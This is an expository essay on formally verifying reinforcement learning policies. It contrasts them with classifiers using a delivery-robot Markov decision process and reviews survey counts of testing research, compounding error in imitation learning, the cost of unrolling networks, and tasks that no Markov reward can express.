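# Verifying reinforcement learning: why research has concentrated on classifiers, and which methods must be adapted

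## What is verified in a classifier and in a reinforcement learning policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Verification means establishing that a system satisfies a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Most research on verifying learned systems has dealt with classifiers, programs that assign a label to a single input such as a photograph. Unlike a classifier, an agent changes its situation each time it acts, and must then act in the new one. Agents may have received less attention because these changes are "under-formalised". Whether that is true depends on what the word means, and on what a proof about an agent would have to cover that a proof about a classifier does not.

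Textbooks usually divide machine learning into three kinds. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples with the right answer attached, such as photographs marked "person" or "no person", to label new photographs. In unsupervised learning, the data come without answers, and the program learns, for example, to group customers with similar habits or to generate new data that resemble the old. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, and its environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to raise the sum of rewards over time, without being given the right action. The agent's behaviour therefore partly determines the data it learns from.

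Some work that mentions both reinforcement learning and verification does not address whether a policy is correct. Engineers can use a reinforcement learning agent to search for disturbances that make another system fail, as the Stanford AI Lab describes in its overview of black-box safety validation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sketches a reinforcement learning loop that trains a program to find mathematical proofs. In training with automatically checked rewards, a language model receives a reward if, for example, its code passes a set of tests. Passing the tests gives no assurance about the model's next answer.

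### A delivery robot as a Markov decision process

The usual model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write it as a tuple

$$\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$$

where $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$; this is the transition structure. $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

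Suppose a robot carries one parcel down a corridor. It has four states: the depot, a blind corner, the customer's door, and a collision. In each state it can drive or wait. Driving from the depot brings it to the corner with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the wheels slip and it stays at the depot. Driving from the corner brings it to the door with probability 0.95 and into a person with probability 0.05. Waiting leaves the state unchanged, and the run ends when the robot reaches the door or hits a person.

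A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, write it $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes it. Suppose the robot always drives at the depot, and at the corner drives with probability 0.8 and otherwise waits. Once the policy is fixed, the actions drop out of the model and only probabilities of moving between states remain:

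$$P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_{a \in A} \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s,a,s')$$

This is the induced Markov chain. From the corner, it leads to the door with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, to a collision with probability 0.04, and back to the corner with probability 0.2. A run is one path through the chain, together with the actions taken along it. The chance of a collision at the next step from the corner is 0.04, but the chance that the run ends in a collision is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.76) = 0.05, because a robot that waits faces the same probabilities again. The policy alone is not enough to calculate this figure.

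The policy and its environment form a closed loop, in which the robot's action affects what it senses next, and what it senses affects its next action. If the building's owner fences off the corner, the collision probability falls to zero even though the policy hasn't changed. A claim that a policy is safe is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the environment.

### The two properties as formulas

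Suppose the robot's camera feeds a classifier $f$ that computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, put verification problems of this type in one general form: if the input lies in a set $\mathcal{X}$, the output lies in a set $\mathcal{Y}$. The standard instance is local robustness. For a given photograph $x_0$ with label $i^*$ it reads

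$$\forall x:\quad \|x - x_0\|_p \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f_{i^*}(x) > f_j(x) \ \text{ for all } j \ne i^*$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest disturbance allowed and the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures its size; with $p = \infty$ it is the largest change to any single pixel value. The formula quantifies over the infinitely many inputs in a small region around $x_0$, but that region is fixed in advance, and each input requires only one evaluation of the network. The property is also fairly weak, because if $i^*$ is the label that the network already gives to $x_0$, robustness can hold for a photograph that the network gets wrong.

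For a policy, the corresponding requirement is that no run from the initial states reaches a collision. Marzari and colleagues state it for deterministic dynamics, where the starting state settles the whole run. With chance in the model, the formula needs a quantifier over runs:

$$\forall s_0 \in \mathcal{X}_0,\ \forall (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots) \text{ possible under } \pi \text{ and } P,\ \forall t \ge 0:\quad s_t \notin S_{\text{unsafe}}$$

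Whoever specifies this property chooses the initial states $\mathcal{X}_0$ and the unsafe states $S_{\text{unsafe}}$. $\pi$ and $P$, applied in turn, generate everything in between, and $P$ has no counterpart in the robustness formula. Where some risk is unavoidable, a weaker version bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state: $\Pr(\exists t: s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}}) \le \delta$. The delivery robot fails the strict version, but it passes the probabilistic one for $\delta = 0.05$, though not for $\delta = 0.01$.

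Step-wise verification applies the classifier's formula to a policy, with actions in place of labels. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a navigation policy receives laser range readings and chooses between forward, left and right. An obstacle stands directly ahead, $\mathcal{X}$ contains all readings within sensor noise of the true ones, and the policy must never select "forward" on any of them. Any off-the-shelf neural network verifier can check this without a model of the environment. The check does not cover whether turning left takes the robot somewhere from which every action ends in a collision. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be locally robust at every time step and still violate safety as errors compound. Multi-step verification, which examines whole runs, is meant to catch such cases.

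| | Classifier robustness | Step-wise check of a policy | Multi-step check of a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifies over | inputs near one input | observations near one observation | runs from the initial states |
| Network evaluations per case | one | one | one per time step |
| Model of the environment | not needed | not needed | needed |
| A counterexample is | an input | an observation | a run |

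(Readers who go from one survey to the other should watch the letter $\mathcal{Y}$. For Liu and colleagues it is the set of permitted outputs, while the definitions of Marzari and colleagues use it for the forbidden ones.)

A classifier that triggers the robot's brakes is also part of a closed loop, so the type of network does not determine which column applies. Proving that the classifier's labels are robust does not prove that the robot stops in time.

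### Safety, liveness and reward

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Leslie Lamport (1977) divided the properties one has to prove about a program into safety and liveness. In the now-standard informal version, safety means that something bad never happens, and liveness means that something good eventually happens. For a delivery robot, "no collision" is a safety property and "the parcel reaches the door" is a liveness property. Both are needed, because a robot that waits at the depot forever avoids collisions but never delivers the parcel. Writers on AI often use "safety" more loosely. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, say explicitly that they mean the most important requirements of any kind.

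Safety and liveness require different proofs. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, which is a set of states that contains the initial states, contains no bad state, and has no transition leading out. With the corner fenced off, the depot, the corner and the door form such a set, so checking the transitions out of these three states proves safety for runs of any length. A liveness proof typically needs a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of legs left to the door. This argument fails for the robot because its wheels can slip. They could slip at every step, so it is false that every run leaves the depot, although the probability of never leaving is zero. Anyone verifying a stochastic system therefore has to specify whether a property should hold on every run or with probability one.

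The difference also affects testing. A single finite run can refute a safety property, for example if it contains a collision, but it cannot refute "the robot eventually arrives", because a robot that has not arrived after an hour may still arrive. Testers avoid this problem by setting a deadline, since "arrives within ten minutes" is a safety property.

The reward function scores the robot's behaviour but does not define which behaviour is acceptable. Suppose the robot gains 10 points for a delivery and loses 100 for a collision. The expected reward for driving on from the corner is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and waiting earns nothing, so the optimal policy drives on and hits a person in one attempt out of twenty. If the penalty is above 190 points, the optimal policy never leaves the corner. A policy can therefore maximize expected reward and still violate the specification, so verification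 needs a separate statement of what is acceptable.

### What a proof, an estimate and a test can establish

A proof covers every case that the formula quantifies over, but its conclusion holds only relative to the model. For the delivery robot, the model is four states and a table of probabilities, so the proof applies to a real corridor only to the extent that the table describes that corridor accurately.

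Liu and colleagues define two standard terms for judging programs that search for such proofs. A solver is sound if the property holds whenever the solver returns "holds". It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. Many useful solvers give up completeness for speed by over-approximation, which means computing a set that contains every real output and possibly others. For example, if a network makes two copies of a number between 0 and 1 and subtracts one from the other, the output is always 0. A solver that bounds each copy separately can conclude only that the difference lies between −1 and 1, so it cannot confirm that the output stays below 0.5. Landers and Doryab describe this weakness of interval bounds, which ignore dependencies between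 quantities. In a closed loop, the over-estimate from one step feeds into the next.

A statistical estimate from a sample of runs gives a bound on the failure probability and a confidence level. After 1,000 independent simulated deliveries without a collision, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the collision probability is below about 0.3 per cent under the conditions of those runs. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that drives a million miles without intervention, and conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles. The usual calculation gives only about 63 per cent confidence in that bound; at 95 per cent, the bound is roughly three failures per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues also raise a more serious problem, which is that people may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. The estimate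 would then no longer apply, because the cars would have helped change the conditions in which they drive.

Testing, in the narrow sense of looking for failures, can refute a property but cannot establish it. A failure is any violation of the specification, as defined in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021). *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes verification from falsification, the search for a counterexample, which guarantees nothing if it finds none. Twenty trial deliveries with the robot above would pass without a collision 36 per cent of the time. But falsification needs far fewer assumptions about the policy and the environment, and engineers can work with any failing run it finds.

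### Three meanings of "under-formalised"

Reinforcement learning already has a mathematical model of transitions, the MDP, so the complaint that it is under-formalised is wrong if it means that no such model exists. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that deals in proofs about systems, has long had its own model. Manganaris and colleagues present the classical version, a transition system with states, actions, a relation that lists the possible transitions, initial states, and labels for what is true in each state. A behaviour of the system is a sequence of states. Replacing the relation with probabilities gives something very close to an MDP.

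The complaint could also mean that there is no agreed specification, which is partly right. Local robustness can be reused from one classifier to the next by changing $x_0$ and $\epsilon$, but policies have no such default. Even for the delivery robot, someone has to decide whether a collision includes a person walking into the robot while it stands still. Marzari and colleagues report that multi-step verification lacks standard benchmarks, which they attribute to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and temporal requirements. But classifiers are not clearly better off. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that engineers routinely write safety specifications when they design controllers, and that one can formalise the safety of a whole vehicle even where nobody can formalise correctness for its object detector. "Touch nobody" is easier to write down than a definition of what a person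 looks like in pixels. Robustness avoids that definition because it requires only that the label stay the same. The shortage of specifications is most serious for open-ended tasks, such as a chatbot that must never give harmful advice.

The last meaning of the complaint, and the most forceful, is that no trustworthy model of the particular environment exists. Landers and Doryab describe reinforcement learning as the control of an *incompletely known* MDP, one that can be written in notation but whose numerical values are missing. The 0.05 at the blind corner, for example, is invented. In a real corridor somebody would have to measure it, and it would vary with the time of day. Many agents train in a simulator, which supplies sample runs for tests and estimates but may not supply $P$ in a form that a proof can use. Marzari and colleagues report that most existing methods assume dynamics that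 are known or accurately approximated. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without any such model, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, which are the step-wise properties.

Small errors in the model matter because they compound over long runs. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a specification proved over $n$ steps should hold in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37 per cent over a thousand steps. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions but says that they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn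 models that can be formally analysed, and cites early results in which the learned model's error can be measured.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every method of assurance depends on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This seems a sound reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to be dangerous, a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This is less convincing, because an agent needs accurate predictions only for the plans it carries out, whereas the collision property covers every run. More practically, they suggest putting the uncertainty into the model. If we know only that the collision probability at the blind corner lies between 0.02 and 0.08, a verifier can check every value in the range and certify that at most 8 per cent of deliveries end in a collision.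 The reliability of this guarantee depends on the evidence for the upper limit of 0.08.

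## What counts of the published research show

The best-known evidence that researchers neglected reinforcement learning comes from a review of 144 papers, only one of which was assigned to it. In *Machine Learning Testing*, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) collected research on testing machine-learning systems, defining testing as any activity that looks for differences between required and actual behaviour. They assigned 119 of the papers to supervised learning, three to unsupervised learning and one to reinforcement learning. A journal published the review in 2022, but the collection stopped in June 2019, so these counts describe the field's early years. The total number of papers had grown from 47 at the end of 2017 to 118 a year later.

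### The 2019 count

Zhang and colleagues ran 81 searches in three databases, pairing phrases such as "machine learning", "deep learning" and "neural network" with "test", "bug" or "trustworthiness". No query contained the words "reinforcement learning". The searches produced 50 papers, and references in those papers led to another 59. The reviewers then e-mailed the authors they had found, who suggested 35 more.

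They also counted search hits for the three names to check whether the imbalance simply reflected the popularity of each kind of learning. The last column below gives the number of testing papers divided by the number of Google Scholar hits.

| Kind of learning | Google Scholar hits | Google hits | Testing papers (of 144) | Testing papers per million Scholar hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 1.61 million | 73.5 million | 119 | 74 |
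| Unsupervised | 0.62 million | 17.7 million | 3 | 4.8 |
| Reinforcement | 2.56 million | 74.8 million | 1 | 0.4 |

(At least 21 papers belong to none of the three rows.)

Reinforcement learning had more hits than supervised learning on both search engines, so a general lack of interest in it does not explain the gap. Hits are a crude measure, because people who train agents nearly always write "reinforcement learning", while people who train image classifiers may never write "supervised learning". But wording alone seems unlikely to explain the gap in the last column, which is nearly 190 to one.

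Most of the papers were on supervised learning, and unsupervised learning was nearly as neglected as reinforcement learning, contrary to the usual reading that only reinforcement learning was neglected. Unsupervised learning had about twelve times as many papers per search hit as reinforcement learning, but this ratio is based on three papers for unsupervised learning and one for reinforcement learning, so a single overlooked paper on reinforcement learning would halve it.

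Testers have neglected unsupervised learning almost as much as reinforcement learning, even though a program that groups customers by their habits, for example, has no transitions between states. Something other than transitions must have kept testers away from unsupervised learning, and it may also explain why they neglected reinforcement learning.

The count of one in 144 also covers only testing, because Zhang and colleagues left out papers that prove properties formally and referred readers to another survey for those. It is therefore no evidence about research on solvers or model checkers. They also categorised papers by how the system learned, not by whether the test followed its behaviour over time. For example, their review describes work by O'Kelly and colleagues, who simulated traffic to estimate how often an autonomous vehicle would crash. This tests a closed loop, but the review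 does not list it under reinforcement learning. The only paper listed there is by Uesato and colleagues, who trained a predictor of an agent's failures to find rare ones more efficiently.

At about the same time, a separate team also concluded that the testing of reinforcement learning needed more attention. For *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs*, Sherin, Khan and Iqbal (2019) started with 1,654 papers published up to January 2019 and kept 37. Since both teams searched the same few years of a small literature, their agreement is more a check on how Zhang and colleagues classified papers than a second body of evidence.

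### Growth since 2019

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) found 18 papers from 2018 to early 2023 that test or verify policies. More than half dated from 2022 or early 2023. The reviewers started from the 2022 editions of leading venues in AI, planning and software engineering rather than a keyword search, then followed references and went through the papers in three related surveys. Starting from 2022 favours recent work, which accounts for some of the apparent rise. The reviewers say the review is not exhaustive, so 18 is a minimum.

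Their selection shows how much the count depends on what is classified as reinforcement learning. It includes DeepRoad, a tool that redraws a driving scene with rain or snow and checks that the driving network's output stays the same. Zhang and colleagues also describe DeepRoad but do not count it as reinforcement learning. Both choices are defensible, because DeepRoad tests a network that drives but processes one image at a time.

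The most thorough count devoted to reinforcement learning is in *Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed, 2026), which analysed 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025. About 28 of them, or 57 per cent, appeared in 2023 and 2024. Sunba and colleagues call those two years the peak, although their data for 2025 cover only five months. They also describe their review as the first on testing reinforcement learning systems, which is true only if one excludes Mazouni and colleagues' overlapping work on neural policies.

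Sunba and colleagues identify eleven main gaps in this literature. For example, researchers have not validated their testing frameworks in real-world applications, and they have too few tests for goals specific to reinforcement learning, such as generalising to new situations. Most studies examine the robustness or safety of a single agent, and they tend to use simple tasks. Because of chance, a test that exposes a fault on one run may miss it on the next. Test oracles, the procedures that decide whether a run passed or failed, are still underdeveloped.

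The newest and largest count, in *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), has a wider subject, the validation of systems that act over many steps. Mirto and colleagues collected 262 papers from January 2019 to March 2026, 209 of them from 2025 or later. Much of this growth concerns agents built on language models, because the main query included terms such as "agentic" and "LLM agent" but did not mention reinforcement learning. They did accept reinforcement learning papers that contributed a way of checking whole runs, but did not record how many.

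Their figures show that researchers no longer neglect behaviour over many steps, at least when they evaluate it by scoring. The largest group, 105 papers, is about whether an agent behaves acceptably on its tasks, and 97 of those contribute a benchmark, a set of tasks with a scoring method. Only 14 papers are mainly about what the review calls temporal validity. The term mostly refers to whether evidence about a system stays valid as the system and its surroundings change after deployment, and has little to do with temporal logic. The count again mostly leaves out formal verification, because Mirto and colleagues treat model checking and proofs about physical systems as background.

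None of these three reviews also counted research on supervised learning, so they cannot show whether reinforcement learning's share has risen. A 2025 review covering all kinds of deep learning suggests that this share is still small, at least for one family of testing methods.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers from October 2017 to April 2025 on methods that choose test inputs to exercise as much of a network's internal behaviour as possible. MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, appears in 64 of the papers. Only two papers examined how coverage relates to the reward an agent earns. The search query included "deep reinforcement learning", so a missing search term does not explain why the review found so little work on it.

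### Single decisions and whole runs

Research on verifying policies is also unbalanced, with many more step-wise methods than multi-step ones. By a recount, Marzari and colleagues' table of available methods has 17 rows, of which 14 are step-wise and three are multi-step. The multi-step rows are a method that learns and proves a certificate of stability, a monitor that watches the agent while it runs, and a method for temporal-logic tasks with a probabilistic guarantee. Eleven of the 17 rows offer formal rather than probabilistic guarantees, and the stability certificate is the only multi-step method among them.

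The table slightly undercounts the multi-step methods described in the surrounding text. It marks the work of Carr and colleagues on policies with memory as step-wise, but the text cites that work as an example of specifying properties over whole runs. The table also omits a method by Everett and colleagues that follows the reachable states of a closed loop through time, which the text presents as representative of multi-step verification. Reclassifying the first and adding the second gives five multi-step methods out of 18, still a clear minority.

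The table measures the supply of tools. Many of the step-wise entries are general neural network verifiers, which are included because an engineer can apply them to a policy and could have been built without any interest in reinforcement learning. Marzari and colleagues also give no search terms or inclusion rules, so the proportion reflects their selection. It is still consistent with two other surveys. Mazouni and colleagues observe that most work on neural network verification looks at single calls of the network, as in image classification, and Landers and Doryab describe techniques for verifying networks as the foundation on which methods for deep reinforcement learning build.

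### Work published under other names

Engineers were checking closed loops long before neural networks were trained to control them. Manganaris and colleagues trace the specification languages back to temporal logic in 1977. Methods followed for model checking probabilistic systems and hybrid systems, the latter combining continuous motion with discrete switching, and roboticists applied such methods to controllers with no learned parts. For learned controllers, Manganaris and colleagues cite separate surveys of certificate functions, two kinds of reachability analysis, safe learning, and cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process. They know of no earlier survey that brought this work together for learned robot policies.

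A search for "machine learning" together with "test" or "bug" will miss much of the relevant work. For example, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, by Everett and colleagues, has none of those words in its title. It dates from 2021, too late for the count by Zhang and colleagues, but comparable work had appeared in time. Mazouni and colleagues mention a systematic review by Zhang and Li (a different Zhang) of cyber-physical systems that contain neural networks. That review drew on papers from 2011 to 2018, the same years in which the count by Zhang and colleagues found only one paper on reinforcement learning. However, some of the networks in those systems may not have been trained by reinforcement learning.

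Where reviewers look affects their counts as much as the words they use. Of the papers Zhang and colleagues collected, 38 per cent came from software engineering venues and 19 per cent from AI venues. Mazouni and colleagues included no control-theory conference among their starting points, although one of the three multi-step methods in Marzari and colleagues' table first appeared at such a conference.

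Mirto and colleagues measured the effect by recalculating their results without the 110 papers found only in IEEE Xplore, a large library of engineering publications that they had searched with a broader query than the other databases. This removed all six safety papers that reported testing a system in a loop with a physical process or a simulation of one. A reviewer who had skipped that library would have wrongly reported that there were none. In the recalculated results, the share of papers on regulation also fell, from 13.4 to 3.9 per cent.

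So the counts understate how much work there is on closed loops, though they don't show by how much. A fuller count would not necessarily find as much work on reinforcement learning as on supervised learning, because Zhang and colleagues left out formal proofs for every kind of learning, and including proofs about classifiers would have raised the supervised total too.

### Candidate explanations

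One of the two reasons Zhang and colleagues suggest for the imbalance they found is that researchers naturally begin with the techniques that they and everyone else know and use. Reinforcement learning ranks first in their own search hits, which counts against this explanation. The explanation could still be right, because software engineers often wrote the testing papers and may have known less about reinforcement learning than its overall popularity suggests. None of the reviews measured what testers knew.

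Their other reason is that labels make it easy to judge whether a test has found an error. This explanation also covers unsupervised learning, which lacks labels too. It is less convincing for agents than it first appears, because a simulator can report a collision without any labels. Testers of classifiers don't always use labels either. DeepRoad needs none for its snowy street, because it only compares the network's outputs before and after the snow is added.

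Shared datasets and tools may also explain why research has concentrated on classifiers. A researcher with a new way of testing image classifiers can try it on MNIST the same day and compare the result with dozens of earlier papers. Guo and colleagues found that the same few image collections and network designs recur throughout the literature they reviewed. Agents have shared environments too, and Marzari and colleagues compare verifiers on policies for standard tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. But those comparisons concern single decisions, and multi-step verification has no standard benchmark. The counts show that shared datasets and concentrated research occur together, but not which came first, since researchers may use MNIST because they had already decided to study classifiers.

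Unlike the other explanations, the separation between research communities would mean that some of the neglect is only apparent. It could also cause real neglect if software testers and control theorists seldom read each other's papers and so don't adopt each other's methods. A study of who cites whom might show whether this is happening, but a count of papers cannot.

Finally, policies may be harder to verify than classifiers. A policy's network runs at every time step, and Landers and Doryab point out that this worsens the scaling problems verifiers already have with a single run.

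| Explanation | Few papers on reinforcement learning in 2019 | Few papers on unsupervised learning in 2019 | Growth in testing agents since then | Mostly step-wise verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | only if testers differed from researchers at large | yes | yes | no |
| Labels | yes | yes | no | no |
| Shared datasets and tools | yes | partly | yes, as tools accumulate | yes |
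| Separate communities | yes | no | no | partly |
| Intrinsic difficulty | yes | no | no | yes |

The growth helps distinguish between these factors because only some of them can change within a few years. Testing an agent was no easier in principle in 2024 than in 2019, but the literature grew from one known paper to several dozen, so difficulty alone cannot explain the earlier lack of research. The growth also counts against the lack of labels as an explanation, since reinforcement learning still does without them. However, research on testing every kind of machine learning was expanding at the time, so the number of papers on agents may have risen without their share increasing.

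Unfamiliarity with reinforcement learning cannot explain why most tools for verifying policies are step-wise, because people who verify policies have already chosen to work on reinforcement learning. The reason could be that researchers inherited tools built for single decisions, or that sequences of decisions are intrinsically harder to verify, and the counts cannot distinguish between these explanations. Both may be true, since tools for single decisions may be plentiful because single decisions were the easier problem to solve.

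To tell the two explanations apart, a reviewer would have to search with the vocabulary of control theory and model checking as well as machine learning, and record whether the property in each paper concerned one output or a whole run. None of these reviews does both. If inherited tools are the main cause, multi-step verification should spread quickly once researchers share closed-loop benchmarks. If difficulty is the main cause, the number of papers may rise, but the verified systems will stay small.

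## What theory says about verifying a sequence of decisions

Whether sequences of decisions are inherently harder to verify than single decisions is partly a mathematical question. In the NASA memorandum *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, van Wesel and Goodloe (2017) made an early version of the distinction between step-wise and multi-step verification. Once training has stopped and the agent always takes the action it rates best, checking single decisions requires only the policy, but checking requirements about the results of several actions also takes a model of the environment.

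Their example is an automatic gearbox controlled by a reinforcement learning agent. The rule "never shift down in first gear" concerns single decisions, but "never push the engine above 6,000 revolutions per minute" depends on how the car responds. For the second rule, they suggest using a model of the car's response to calculate the probability of a violation, and requiring that probability to be at most, say, one in 100,000. An agent can learn such a model during training, but the calculated probability is then reliable only if the training conditions resemble those on the road.

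Van Wesel and Goodloe saw some advantages in reinforcement learning, which seemed to them the most transparent and best understood kind of machine learning. They also pointed out that a monitor can easily check an agent's discrete actions while the agent runs. For example, it can block a downshift in first gear. A classifier is harder to monitor because there is usually no correct label to compare with its output, so the monitor cannot tell whether "no person" is the right label for a photograph.

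### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

Statistical guarantees for classifiers usually assume that inputs arrive independently and follow the same distribution as the training examples. Van Wesel and Goodloe note that this assumption is always false to some degree. It fails systematically for a policy, because the policy's actions determine its later inputs.

The best-known measure of the damage comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions, such as a driver's steering, from recorded runs. The result is due to Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*:

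$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \epsilon T^2$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\hat\pi$ is the learner, and $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps. The cost at each step is between 0 and 1. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the *expert* visits.

An informal derivation in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square. The learner makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If it never gets back on track, it pays the full cost for all $T-t+1$ remaining steps, so its expected loss is

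$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; \min\{T,\ \epsilon T^2\}$$

With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, this sum is about 4.9 for a run of 100 steps and about 368 for a run of 1,000 steps, so it grows about 75-fold when the run is ten times as long. A classifier with the same error rate would make an average of 0.1 mistakes on 100 photographs and one mistake on 1,000.

The quadratic growth can occur. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a program that predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. By their formula, a program that is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time when given the correct previous item makes about 4.7 mistakes in 100 items when it relies on its own predictions.

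The same point is often made with the simpler calculation applied earlier to model errors. If a policy has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of failing at each step, it has about a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 steps. This is not specific to policies, since a classifier with the same error rate is just as likely to make at least one mistake in labelling 1,000 independent photographs. Unlike a policy's mistake, though, the classifier's has no effect on the next input. The assumption of independence can also mislead. If a policy fails only in fog, its failures cluster in a few runs, and the share of runs with a failure may be much lower than 63 per cent.

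Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner trains again on all the data so far. If $\epsilon$ is now the error rate on the learner's own runs, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If recovery is impossible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger did better than earlier methods in tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

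The quadratic term, however, applies to losses that add up over a run, whereas each run either satisfies or violates a safety property. The learner and the expert visit the same states until they first disagree, so the probability that they disagree within $T$ steps is at most $\epsilon T$. The learner's probability of violating a safety property therefore exceeds the expert's by at most $\epsilon T$, even if recovery from a mistake is impossible. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the bound is 10 percentage points over 100 steps, but over 1,000 steps it reaches 100 percentage points and is useless.

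Changes in the input distribution also affect proofs less than they affect statistical estimates. If someone proves "never shift down in first gear" for every state in which the car is in first gear, the proof holds whichever states the policy reaches. A proof of local robustness around recorded states is more limited, because the policy may reach states that are not close to any of them.

### The cost of unrolling

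A solver can work out what several decisions in a row can lead to by chaining together copies of the policy's network, one for each time step. Landers and Doryab point out that checking $t$ consecutive decisions of a network with $n$ nodes is like checking one network with $t \cdot n$ nodes, which raises the worst-case amount of computation from $2^n$ to $2^{t \cdot n}$. The 2 comes from the ReLU, a common type of node that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. An exact solver may have to consider both cases at every node.

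For a network with 20 nodes, verifying one decision means checking at most $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million. Verifying ten decisions separately takes at most about ten million checks, but verifying them as a chain takes up to $2^{200}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. At a billion combinations per second, the separate checks would take about a hundredth of a second and the chained check up to $5 \times 10^{43}$ years.

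These are worst cases. Verifying such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth on every problem, but many problems are far easier because most of the combinations cannot occur. A classifier with 200 nodes has the same worst case of $2^{200}$, and solvers can often handle larger classifiers. By this calculation, ten decisions by a small policy can be as hard to verify as one decision by a network ten times the size, which is a difference of degree. The calculation also leaves out the environment. If an action can have several outcomes, the solver has to follow all of them.

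More importantly, the bound applies only to proofs that unroll the run. An inductive proof uses an invariant, which is a set of states like the one for the corridor with the fenced-off corner. It only has to show that one decision from any state in the set leads to a state in the set. The conclusion then holds for runs of any length. The proof needs only one copy of the network, so the worst case for the network with 20 nodes stays at about a million combinations. But someone has to find such a set, and the check has to cover all of it instead of a small region around one input. If the search for a set fails, the policy may still be safe. Unrolling covers only $t$ steps, but it can find an actual failing run.

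### Tasks that no reward can express

The reward function used to train an agent can fail as a specification for verifying it. A badly chosen reward can favour a policy that hits people, as it did for the delivery robot. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be specified by any Markov reward, that is, one that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

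Suppose a robot passes two junctions and must turn left at exactly one of them, and its state records only where it is. Let $r_1(L)$ be the reward for turning left at the first junction, and so on, with any discount included in $r_2$. Then

$$[r_1(L) + r_2(R)] + [r_1(R) + r_2(L)] = [r_1(L) + r_2(L)] + [r_1(R) + r_2(R)]$$

The left side is the total reward for the two permitted routes, and the right side is the total for the two forbidden ones. Because the totals are equal, the permitted routes cannot both earn more than both forbidden ones. Abel and colleagues give an example of this type and compare it to the logical function XOR ("one or the other but not both").

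The problem disappears if the robot's state also records its first turn, because the reward at the second junction can then depend on that turn. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that the negative results concern rewards that are Markov in the same state space as the environment. Engineers can give such rewards the memory they lack, but this requires a larger state space.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and looked for a reward that made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly all the settings they tried, some sets had no such reward, so the problem is not limited to contrived examples. Some of these failures are harmless. For example, no reward can distinguish two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, but a verifier does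 not need to distinguish them.

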